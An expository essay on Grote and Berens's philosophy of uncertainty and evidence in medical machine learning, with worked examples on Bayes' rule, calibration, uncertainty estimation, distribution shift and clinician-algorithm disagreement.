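# Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens on uncertainty and evidence in medical machine learning

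## What it means to treat an algorithm's output as diagnostic evidence

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens study how medical judgment changes when part of a diagnosis comes from machine learning, software that extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules written by experts. Grote is a philosopher of machine learning who worked for years at the University of Tübingen and, according to Grote's website, recently moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg. Berens trained in bioinformatics and philosophy (ERM 2019 conference biography, *Philipp Berens*), is Professor of Data Science at Tübingen, and directs the Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health (University of Tübingen, *Award for Philipp Berens and Thomas Euler*, 2026). In their first joint paper, Grote was the main author, and Berens wrote the primer on machine learning and commented on the rest.

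Five papers carry most of their thinking on uncertainty and evidence:

- *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2020)
- *Trustworthy Medical AI Systems Need to Know When They Don't Know* (Grote, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2021)
- *How Competitors Become Collaborators* (Grote and Berens, *Bioethics*, online 2021, in print 2022)
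- *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* (2023) (Grote and Berens, *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*)
- *Machine Learning in Healthcare and the Methodological Priority of Epistemology over Ethics* (Grote, *Inquiry*, 2024)

Grote and Berens published two more joint papers in 2024, both on newer systems. *A Paradigm Shift?* discusses medical large language models, and they wrote *Foundation Models in Healthcare Require Rethinking Reliability* with Timo Freiesleben.

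"Algorithmic evidence" is a phrase from the 2023 paper. It means a machine-learning model's output, treated as one piece of evidence for or against a diagnosis, alongside the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results.

### Diagnosis as the revision of probabilities

A single observation rarely settles a diagnosis, so a clinician takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests and perhaps asks a colleague, reconsidering after each step which diseases remain plausible. Because she cannot reach certainty, she starts treatment when a disease is probable enough, given the harms and benefits of treating and the risks of investigating further. Someone with a tick bite may get antibiotics even if infection is fairly unlikely, because the drugs do less harm than the disease would.

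Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how far a new finding should move such a probability. It needs the pre-test probability, or prior, which is how likely the disease was before the test. It also needs the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and its specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value*, a paper on the dispute over how much personal judgment goes into the prior, has the rule for a positive result in this form:

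probability after a positive result = (prior × sensitivity) ÷ [prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × (1 − specificity)]

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of them have the disease. The test comes back positive for 90 of the 100 sick patients and, by mistake, for 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Half of the positive results are correct, so a positive result raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%. If only 1% of the patients have the disease, the same test comes back positive for 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so the probability of disease after a positive result is 9 in 108, or about 8%. After a positive result, a doctor might reasonably treat a patient in the 10% group and send one in the 1% group for another test.

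The calculation is shorter in odds. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9 whatever the prior, so odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, and odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99. The likelihood ratio therefore measures how strong the evidence is, separately from how probable the disease ends up being.

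Algorithms are subject to the same arithmetic. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, apply it to a model that looks for a tendency towards atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in electrocardiograms recorded while the heart is beating normally. The model had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 79.5% in a study population where 8.4% had the condition. A positive output there meant a 26% chance of atrial fibrillation. The same output means a 1.9% chance among 50-year-olds in general, about 0.5% of whom have the condition. The likelihood ratio of a positive output is only 3.85. A negative output lowers the probability to about 2% in the study population and 0.13% among the 50-year-olds, and Haverkamp and colleagues conclude that the model is better at ruling the condition out than at establishing it.

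### How a network arrives at a confidence score

Most models attach a number to their answer, which we ignore if we treat a model as a test that comes out positive or negative. The number comes from a rule the model learns. Grote (2021) writes in *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies* that doctors combine tacit knowledge, rules of thumb and statistics, whereas a machine-learning algorithm develops a mathematical rule that links an input to an output.

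*Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017), which Berens co-authored, is a good example from his own field. The study used 35,126 training photographs of the retina, which clinicians had graded from 0 (no diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes) to 4 (the most advanced stage). The model was a deep neural network, made up of many layers of simple units. Each layer performs a small calculation on the numbers from the layer before, starting with the image's pixels. Training compares the network's output with the clinicians' label and slightly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce the error, repeating this many times across the whole collection.

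At the end, the network computes a raw score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax converts these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum. Raw scores of 2.0 for "diseased" and 0.6 for "healthy" become about 0.80 and 0.20. The 0.80 for "diseased" is the model's confidence score. It has the form of a probability, but this arithmetic does not ensure that 80% of the eyes with that score are diseased.

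What a model's score means also depends on choices people make. Leibig and colleagues reduced the five grades of retinopathy to "healthy" and "diseased", once counting mild retinopathy as disease and once counting only moderate or worse. A score of 0.8 is evidence for a different claim in each case. Someone must also choose the threshold above which a score counts as disease. Leibig and colleagues began with 0.5, but a screening service that considers missed cases worse than needless referrals can use a lower threshold, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The sensitivity and specificity used in Bayes' rule therefore depend on the threshold as well as the model.

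### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A confidence score can be read as a probability if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the standard illustration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. If a model scores 100 patients at 0.8 for a disease and only 60 have it, the model is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its success rate by 0.2. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) defines overconfidence by the sign of this difference, so a model is underconfident when it is right more often than its scores imply.

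To check a whole model, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 0.8 confidence and another 100 with 0.6 confidence, and gets 60 right in each group. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.1.

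Guo and colleagues found that a small five-layer network designed in 1998 was well calibrated on a standard set of photographs, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its confidence scores were far higher than its accuracy warranted. Their partial explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the measured error by pushing the scores closer to 1. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so each model has to be checked for overconfidence.

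A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless at the bedside. If 10% of patients have a disease and a model assigns 0.10 to every one of them, then 10% of the patients scored 0.10 are sick, exactly as stated. The model has told no patient apart from any other. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) calls the missing property sharpness, meaning how much of the variation between patients the scores account for, and splits a model's mean squared error accordingly:

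mean squared error = variation in the outcome − sharpness + lack of calibration

Among 1,000 patients at 10% prevalence, the test from the earlier example gives 180 positive results, half of them correct, and 820 negative results, including 10 for patients who are sick. The table compares three ways of assigning probabilities to these patients. Lower error is better.

| Probabilities assigned | Sharpness | Lack of calibration | Mean squared error |
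|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 to positives, 0.012 to negatives | 0.035 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 0.90 to positives, 0.012 to negatives | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.084 |

The overconfident version separates patients as well as the calibrated one, but its error is nearly as large as that of a model that ignores the test. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point with rain forecasts. A forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, but more specific predictions would let people make decisions that suit their own needs. Such predictions are harder to keep calibrated.

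Published studies often report only how well a model separates sick from healthy patients. The usual measure is the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, surveys across medicine have repeatedly found that machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure. A clinician may then know that a model ranks patients well without knowing whether about 80% of the patients it scores at 0.8 have the disease.

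A calibrated score also includes a prior, the share of calibration images that showed disease, and that prior may be wrong for a particular patient. About 27% of the images in the retinal collection showed some retinopathy. If a network calibrated on them returns 0.8 for an image, the odds of disease have risen from 27:73 to 80:20, a factor of roughly 11. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have retinopathy, the same factor gives a probability of about 36%, even if diseased eyes look the same in both places and healthy eyes do too.

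### Two kinds of uncertainty

Calibration describes a model's record over many patients. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient waiting for a result wants to know how reliable it is in her own case. That depends partly on why the model is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, noise or ambiguity in the data, as in a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

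In retinal images, a blurred photograph or an eye on the border between healthy and mildly diseased produces aleatoric uncertainty, while a condition that was rare in the training images produces epistemic uncertainty. A single confidence score does not distinguish between them. A score near 0.5 may mean that half of eyes like this one are diseased, or that the model was trained on too few such eyes to give a reliable estimate.

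In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) illustrate the difference with two heart patients. They drew 1,000 random variants of a heart-disease dataset and trained a simple statistical model on each. The two patients' estimated risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but across the 1,000 models the estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. Slightly different training data would have given the second patient a quite different risk estimate, and Kompa and colleagues would ask for more information before acting on it. Leibig and colleagues found something similar when they analysed retinal images by repeatedly running a network with random parts of it switched off. The ordinary score did not determine how widely the repeated answers spread.

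The division is less tidy than these examples suggest. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more information can reduce, but how much can be reduced depends on the kind of information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added, and *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that extra measurements can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither half of the textbook definition, because no amount of further data from the setting where the model is used would reduce it, yet one observation obtained by other means removes it.

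Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which contradict each other with full certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can still help a clinician decide what to do next. When a photograph is blurred, for example, taking another may help, while adding thousands of training images will not.

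### Three kinds of opacity

A clinician who doubts a colleague's diagnosis can ask for the reasons, but algorithms are often opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how they arrive at their outputs. In their 2020 paper, Grote and Berens adopt Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity.

An algorithm can be opaque for three reasons. The first is corporate secrecy, where a company doesn't disclose how its product works. The second is a lack of technical training, which leaves a doctor unable to understand a model even when its code and data are open to her. Grote and Berens hold that regulation could in principle address secrecy, and that better education could address the lack of training. The third is mathematical complexity. A deep neural network has so many interacting parameters that neither doctors nor its engineers can translate its calculations into reasons a person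 could follow.

In 2020 Grote and Berens thought the best available remedy for complexity was a visualisation marking the regions of an image that mattered most for the output. Haverkamp and colleagues say that, for electrocardiogram models of the kind discussed above, such maps typically highlight slight changes across several parts of the heartbeat and several recording leads, which a cardiologist looking at the same tracing often cannot see.

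## Where the uncertainty comes from and whether a model can report it

*Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* discusses four sources of uncertainty for clinicians: the opacity of models, the weak theoretical understanding of deep learning, the vulnerability of models and the quality of medical data. A model may return a score of 0.95 for a patient when the clinician doesn't know whether a 0.95 from that model deserves trust. To settle that, she needs what Grote and Berens call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable a source is rather than evidence about the patient.

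### Four reasons to doubt an output

Engineers can build a network that diagnoses well without being able to explain fully why it succeeds on new images. A large network can memorise a whole training set, even if the diagnoses in it are random. Trained on correct diagnoses, the same network usually does well on new patients too, but theory is little help in predicting when it will fail. A clinician therefore depends on test results, and has to guess whether they hold for a patient unlike those in the test.

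Because the network is opaque, a clinician cannot check what a particular output is based on. If most of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, the network may have learned to recognize images from that hospital's camera instead of signs of disease. Its answers would often be correct at that hospital, and she could not distinguish them from answers based on the retina.

Models are also vulnerable to changes that a doctor would not notice. Someone with access to a model can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase the error, and then shift every pixel very slightly in that direction. The picture looks the same, but the diagnosis may change, sometimes with a high confidence score. A new camera can also cause errors, even without an attacker. In either case, the clinician would not see the problem by looking at the image again.

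Poor data can make a model's test results misleading. Suppose graders mislabel 100 of 1,000 test images because they all overlook the same subtle sign. A network whose training has led it to miss the sign too will score 100%, and a network that detects the sign every time will score 90%. A clinician who compares the two scores will choose the worse network.

In the 2023 paper, Grote and Berens then discuss the features a strategy for reducing these uncertainties should have, so that bringing machine learning into clinics has a meaningful medical benefit. No single fix would be enough, because better labels don't make a network less opaque, and a network whose reasoning people can follow may still fail on images from a new camera.

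### Trust without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an algorithm that nobody can follow. They begin with a problem for transparency, which is that a program used to explain an algorithm must itself be trusted. Suppose a second program draws a heat map to show how the algorithm classified a mole. The doctor needs a reason to believe that the map represents what the algorithm did, because the second program may also be opaque and may leave out variables that mattered.

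Their alternative is a form of reliabilism about algorithms, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief based on an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if they cannot reconstruct the calculation. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations:

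- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, including the judgment of specialists who evaluate the system

The view has a lot in its favour. Doctors already use MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how they work, and are still responsible for mistakes made with them. Durán and Jongsma also hold that a justified belief about a result is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it, since doctors and patients still have to weigh risks and values. They therefore don't want doctors to obey an algorithm just because it is reliable. They are less consistent about transparency. They present reliabilism as a way to do without it, but later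 call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

Durán (2026) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that a good record can be worthless, and discusses a network that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It reached an area under the curve of 0.954. When its developers retrained it on random labels, accuracy dropped to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not mere memorisation. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of facial traits. Developers can also manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully. On Durán's account, a system is reliable if people have specified, coded, implemented and maintained it in line with a range of indicators, of which accuracy is only one.

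This answers the objection, but it makes reliabilism demanding in practice. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) surveyed 13 years of studies in high-impact medical informatics journals and found that fewer than 4% had validated their systems on data from outside the settings that supplied the training data. Many published models therefore lack one of the most important indicators of reliability. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

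Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that people form their own beliefs from an algorithm's output, so the same output can lead to a reliable belief in one user and an unreliable one in another. When a robot's screen displays "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. They add that the required reliability depends on the moral stakes. Both points apply to confidence scores in a clinic, where a specialist and a trainee may read the same number.

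### Grote's reply, and what divides the two sides

Grote answered Durán and Jongsma in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don’t know*. He agrees with them that the central problem is how physicians can know whether to trust an algorithm's decisions, and that opacity does not make this problem impossible to solve. An opaque system, he writes, is "still not built on the moon", and developers and physicians can gather higher-order evidence about it. He leaves aside their argument that, because treatment involves value judgments, doctors should not defer blindly to algorithms.

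Grote adds uncertainty quantification, a set of methods for estimating how reliable an individual prediction is. Physicians who cannot evaluate an algorithm's trustworthiness, especially novices, tend to follow it even when it is wrong. A system that flagged its doubtful predictions would give them a reason to be careful in those cases.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) welcomed the proposal, writing that their list of indicators was never meant to be complete and that uncertainty quantification could be added. They also read Grote as conceding that uncertainty quantification cannot secure trust on its own. Grote had asked how much weight an opaque algorithm should carry in treatment decisions, as had Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Durán and Jongsma agreed that this question was still open.

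The reply understates the disagreement. Adding uncertainty quantification to a list of reasons for trusting a system does not settle whether a good overall record is enough or whether the clinician must also know how reliable the output is for a particular patient.

Suppose a model is right about 891 of 900 patients with clear images (99%) but 59 of 100 with blurred images, so it is right about 95% of patients overall. A clinician who knows only the overall figure will trust the model's output on a blurred image far too much. According to *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, a review of the field, deep learning models that typically perform well make rare but egregious errors. Chua, Kim and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Tackling prediction uncertainty in machine learning for healthcare* that users need to know both a model's general accuracy and the degree of confidence in each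 prediction.

A reliabilist can respond by using a narrower record, in this case the one for blurred images. In a preprint of the 2026 chapter, Durán explains reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a track record. This leaves open which range is appropriate for a given patient. We could narrow it by camera, age and other illnesses, but each step leaves fewer earlier patients to learn from, until none remain.

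Grote is right that a model's overall accuracy is too coarse a guide for decisions about individual patients. Uncertainty quantification tries to solve this by using the image itself to estimate how reliable the model's prediction is. But the clinician cannot check that estimate for a single patient. She has reason to believe it only if similar estimates have proved right for many others, so she still has to trust it on reliabilist grounds, because of its track record.

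### Ways to estimate a model's uncertainty

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks, say five, on the same images, each from a different random starting point. Developers then run all five on the new patient's image, taking the average score as the prediction and the spread as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose the five scores for disease are 0.70, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71 and 0.68 in one eye, and 0.99, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.26 in another. Both averages are 0.70, but the second set of scores varies much more, which suggests that the prediction is less certain.

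A quantity called entropy can separate the two cases. For a disease probability *p* it is

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of a score *p* is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest, at 1, when *p* is 0.5. Both eyes have an average score of 0.70, which has an entropy of 0.88. We then calculate the entropy of each network's own score and average the five results. For the first eye this average is also 0.88, so disagreement between the networks contributes almost nothing. For the second eye it is 0.53, and the remaining 0.35 comes from disagreement. Researchers often treat the part due to disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the rest as aleatoric.

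Training many networks takes a lot of computation. Leibig and colleagues instead switched off random parts of a single network on each run, which produces a similar spread of answers with less computation.

Another approach alters the image rather than the network. The software rotates, flips or crops the photograph, or changes its brightness, and runs the network on every version. None of these changes affects whether the eye is diseased, so if the answers switch between "healthy" and "diseased", the prediction may be unreliable. The method only tests the kinds of alteration that someone thought to include.

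Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses. It works as follows:

1. Developers set aside images with known diagnoses that they did not use in training, for example 99 of them.
2. For each image they subtract the score that the network gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A large result means the network did badly.
3. They sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. To cover the correct diagnosis 90% of the time they take the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.80.
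4. For a new patient they keep every diagnosis for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.80, which means every diagnosis that scores at least 0.20.

If the network gives a patient 0.95 for "healthy", 0.04 for "mild" and 0.01 for "moderate", the set contains only "healthy". If the scores are 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, the set contains both "healthy" and "mild", so the clinician knows that the image leaves the diagnosis uncertain.

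The method is attractive because it guarantees mathematically that the set will contain the correct diagnosis at least 90% of the time, provided the new patients and the set-aside patients come from the same population. This holds however poor the network is; a poor network just produces larger sets. But the guarantee is only an average across patients. The sets could be right for 855 of 900 patients with a common form of a disease and only 45 of 100 with a rare form, and coverage would still be 90%. A clinician who relied on that figure for a patient with the rare form would be badly misled, so even with this method, the overall record can be a poor guide to an individual patient.

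### When a model abstains

Once a model has an uncertainty estimate, developers can let it abstain. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system sends every image above a chosen level of uncertainty to an expert. A hospital could also rank patients by uncertainty and have experts work down the list as far as time allows. In the study's tests, the network's uncertainty was higher for the images it misclassified, which makes referral worthwhile.

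Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and the 200 most uncertain images contain 60 of them. Referring these 200 to experts leaves 40 errors among 800 images, so the error rate on the cases the model keeps falls from 10% to 5%. Referring 200 images at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the rate at 10%. However, the experts must also review 140 images that the model had classified correctly, and the 40 remaining errors are ones for which the model's uncertainty was lower than for the images it referred.

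The whole system's total number of errors also depends on the experts. If they correctly diagnose all 200 referred cases, 40 errors remain among the 1,000 patients. If they misdiagnose 10% of the referred cases, the total rises to 60.

Referring a fixed share of images to an expert requires only that the model rank doubtful cases as less certain than safe ones. Referring every image with a confidence score below 0.90 also requires calibration, because an overconfident model will give too many wrong answers scores above 0.90, and an expert will never see them, even if the ranking is good.

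Leibig and colleagues tested referral on retinal images. They aimed to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the levels that Britain's National Health Service recommends. They referred the most uncertain cases first and reached the target by referring 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the network and the difficulty of the task. This is good evidence that the uncertainty estimates carried useful information about errors on images of that kind.

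### Why distribution shift can defeat the warning

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or images a model was trained on and those it is used on. It can reduce accuracy and also disable the methods meant to reveal that loss. A network computes scores for any image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and nothing in the calculation forces those scores towards 0.5. Five networks trained on the same images may agree on a wrong answer. Rotated copies of a photograph all come from the same unfamiliar camera, so comparing them may not reveal the problem. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee because the new patients no longer come from the population used to set the cut-off.

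Suppose the clinic in the example above buys a new camera, which causes the system to make 100 more errors, all with high confidence. The system still refers 200 images.

| | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 1,000 images | 100 | 200 |
| Errors among the 200 referred images | 60 | 60 |
| Errors among the 800 remaining images | 40 (5%) | 140 (17.5%) |

The number of referrals has not changed, so staff who watched only that number would see nothing wrong. They would have to compare some of the model's confident answers with later diagnoses to discover the problem.

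Leibig and colleagues found that whether uncertainty rose for unfamiliar images depended on the task, although they could make the response more robust. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues criticised their field for still testing new methods under unrealistic conditions. Their benchmark includes a change of country, with training images from the United States and test images from India, and a change of severity, with the more advanced stages of retinopathy appearing only in the test. These conditions are closer to what happens when a hospital buys a model developed elsewhere.

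A hospital can reduce the risk by checking calibration on its own patients before relying on the scores, and by repeating the check when its equipment or patient population changes. This requires local cases with confirmed diagnoses, and a small clinic may not have enough of them.

### Foundation models and medical language models

The tests described so far assume a fixed task, such as detecting retinopathy in a photograph. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to many uses. In *Foundation Models in Healthcare Require Rethinking Reliability*, Grote, Freiesleben and Berens argue that these models violate several basic principles behind the standard assessment of reliability, and that we therefore have to reconsider what guarantees would justify trust in them. For a reliabilist, the difficulty is that a clinician can infer little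 from a model's record on one task about its performance on an untested task, and a model with hundreds of possible uses has no single error rate.

A model may give the same image a different prediction or confidence score when it moves to another computing environment. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks measure what a model can do in one chosen environment, and do not fully establish whether its outputs will stay the same in another. The paper treats this consistency as a separate part of reliability that testers should measure directly. A calibration check on the developer's machines may therefore not show how the scores behave on a hospital's machines.

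Language models add a further complication because they generate text, and a sentence has no obvious counterpart to the score for "diseased". Developers can use the probabilities that the model assigns to successive words, but these also reflect choices of phrasing. They can prompt the model to give its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is also generated text and needs a calibration check like any other score. Or they can enter the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning.

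*The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (2025) argues that these systems must signal low confidence when uncertainty is high, and stresses that medical knowledge is provisional. This is a particular problem for methods that judge certainty by how well a model's repeated answers agree. If a model learned a treatment guideline that doctors have since abandoned, it may recommend the old treatment ten times out of ten, and the agreement would look like certainty.

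## What a clinician should do when the algorithm disagrees

Even a clinician with good evidence that a model is reliable has to decide what to do when its output contradicts her own diagnosis. Grote and Berens discuss such a case in their 2020 paper. A doctor diagnoses a patient's skin disease as x with a confidence of 0.8, but the algorithm outputs y with about the same confidence. Should she wake her superior for another opinion, or would the superior be right to be angry, given that the algorithm gave a clear diagnosis?

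### Why the 2020 paper ends in a stalemate

Grote and Berens treat a disagreement between a doctor and an algorithm as peer disagreement, in which two equally competent judges reach different conclusions about the same question. Philosophers disagree about how to respond. On the Equal Weight View, the doctor should become less confident when she learns that a peer has reached another conclusion. On the Steadfast View, she may keep her belief, because her own beliefs have a privileged status for her. Grote and Berens think the first view favours deferring to the algorithm and the second favours the doctor keeping her own judgement. They don't try to settle the debate, so they call the result a stalemate.

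Grote and Berens interpret the Equal Weight View too hastily. If the doctor gave her own judgment and the algorithm's equal weight, she would assign each disease a probability of about 0.5, which is a reason to order another test but not to treat y. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes such a procedure. It adds the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescales the sums to total 1. For x, that gives (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

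A harder problem is that the doctor doesn't know whether the algorithm is her peer. Grote and Berens use the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's conditions for accepting someone's testimony on trust. The source must be so well placed that what it reports is almost certainly knowledge, and it must be better placed than the listener. The listener must also recognise this and know of no contrary evidence. A novice can often tell that a celebrated specialist meets these conditions, but not whether an opaque and possibly overconfident algorithm does. Grote and Berens therefore conclude that deferring to the algorithm "lacks proper epistemic support".

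Grote and Berens also find it tempting for the clinician to defer to the algorithm, because its developers have probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts. The algorithm's output gives her a reason to doubt herself, and she cannot find out whether the doubt is justified. This threatens her epistemic authority, the standing that gives others good reason to accept her judgment.

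A clinician can argue with a colleague who disagrees with her. Grote and Berens cite Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that people are bad at evaluating their own arguments but good at spotting errors in other people's. In *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues also observe that two physicians with opposing views can exchange arguments, but a physician and a decision-support system cannot, even if other software helps the physician interpret the system's result.

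### What calibration would and would not settle

Grote and Berens say that the best decision rule would be clear if the doctor's and the algorithm's confidence were both accurate and well calibrated. They don't spell out the rule, and the example that follows is not theirs.

Suppose that x and y are the only possible diseases and equally common, and that the doctor and the algorithm use independent evidence. Among patients with the same disease, an error by one then doesn't make an error by the other more likely. The doctor's odds for x are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and the algorithm's are 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. If the algorithm is overconfident, and its 0.8 for y should have been 0.6, its odds for x become 0.4 to 0.6. The product is then 8 to 3, and x has a probability of about 0.73.

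The calculation changes again if the diseases are not equally common. Suppose x is four times as common as y and both confidences already take this into account. Multiplying the two odds would count the difference twice, so we divide by the prior odds once: 4 × ¼ ÷ 4 = ¼. The probability of x is now only 0.2, because the doctor's 0.8 for x merely matched how common x is, while the algorithm's 0.8 for the rarer disease required strong evidence.

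The doctor and the algorithm have often worked from the same photograph, so their errors may be correlated. The table shows 200 patients at each of two imaginary hospitals. Half the patients have x and half have y, and the doctor and the algorithm always give a confidence of 0.8.

| Doctor's diagnosis | Algorithm's output | Patients | Have x at hospital A | Have x at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
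| x | x | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| x | y | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| y | x | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| y | y | 80 | 16 | 4 |

At both hospitals, 80 of the 100 patients whom the doctor diagnoses with x have it, and so do 80 of the 100 for whom the algorithm's output is x. The doctor and the algorithm are both perfectly calibrated. But when the doctor's diagnosis is x and the algorithm's output is y, the probability of x is 20% at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. The doctor cannot tell from the two scores which hospital she is in. She needs a record of how earlier disagreements like this turned out. Grote and Berens are therefore too optimistic about what calibration alone would achieve.

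### Deferring to the algorithm

A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch extend this reasoning to machines. If an algorithm outperforms the specialist in all the ways the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, the specialist should adopt the algorithm's diagnosis. This obligation holds only if everything else is equal. It might not hold, for example, if doctors have practical know-how that nobody can encode.

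The argument is persuasive if the algorithm is superior, but Bjerring and Busch assume that it is, and expect this mainly of future systems. They cite a retinal model with an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, and note that the differences shrank considerably when clinicians also had their usual information, such as patient histories. A doctor should adopt an algorithm's probability unchanged only if it already accounts for everything she knows, because otherwise she has evidence to add. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that validated accuracy can sometimes justify deferring, but argues that a clinician who makes a decision together with a patient also needs an explanation of the output.

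*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* provides the kind of record that the two imaginary hospitals lacked. Clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and in 499 of them their first diagnosis differed from the algorithm's. They accepted the algorithm's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, which brought their total to 412 correct diagnoses. Always following the algorithm would have given between 379 and 450, depending on how often it was right in the 71 cases where they rejected its diagnosis and were wrong.

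Experienced clinicians were right more often than novices when they rejected the algorithm's diagnosis. Otology professors rejected it 26 times and were right in 11 of those cases, while junior residents rejected it 48 times and were right in 8. A novice who disagreed with this algorithm therefore had little reason to trust her own judgment over its diagnosis.

Grote and Berens made a similar point in 2020, when they wrote that deferring would seem reasonable, "especially for a novice". Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, quote that sentence without its last four words and class Grote and Berens among the defenders of deference. The sentence gives them some grounds for doing so, and they do call the position milder than Bjerring and Busch's. But Grote and Berens also say in the 2020 paper that no algorithm is foolproof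 and that the decision to defer lacks proper support. They explain why a clinician would feel drawn to defer, and don't recommend deference as a general rule.

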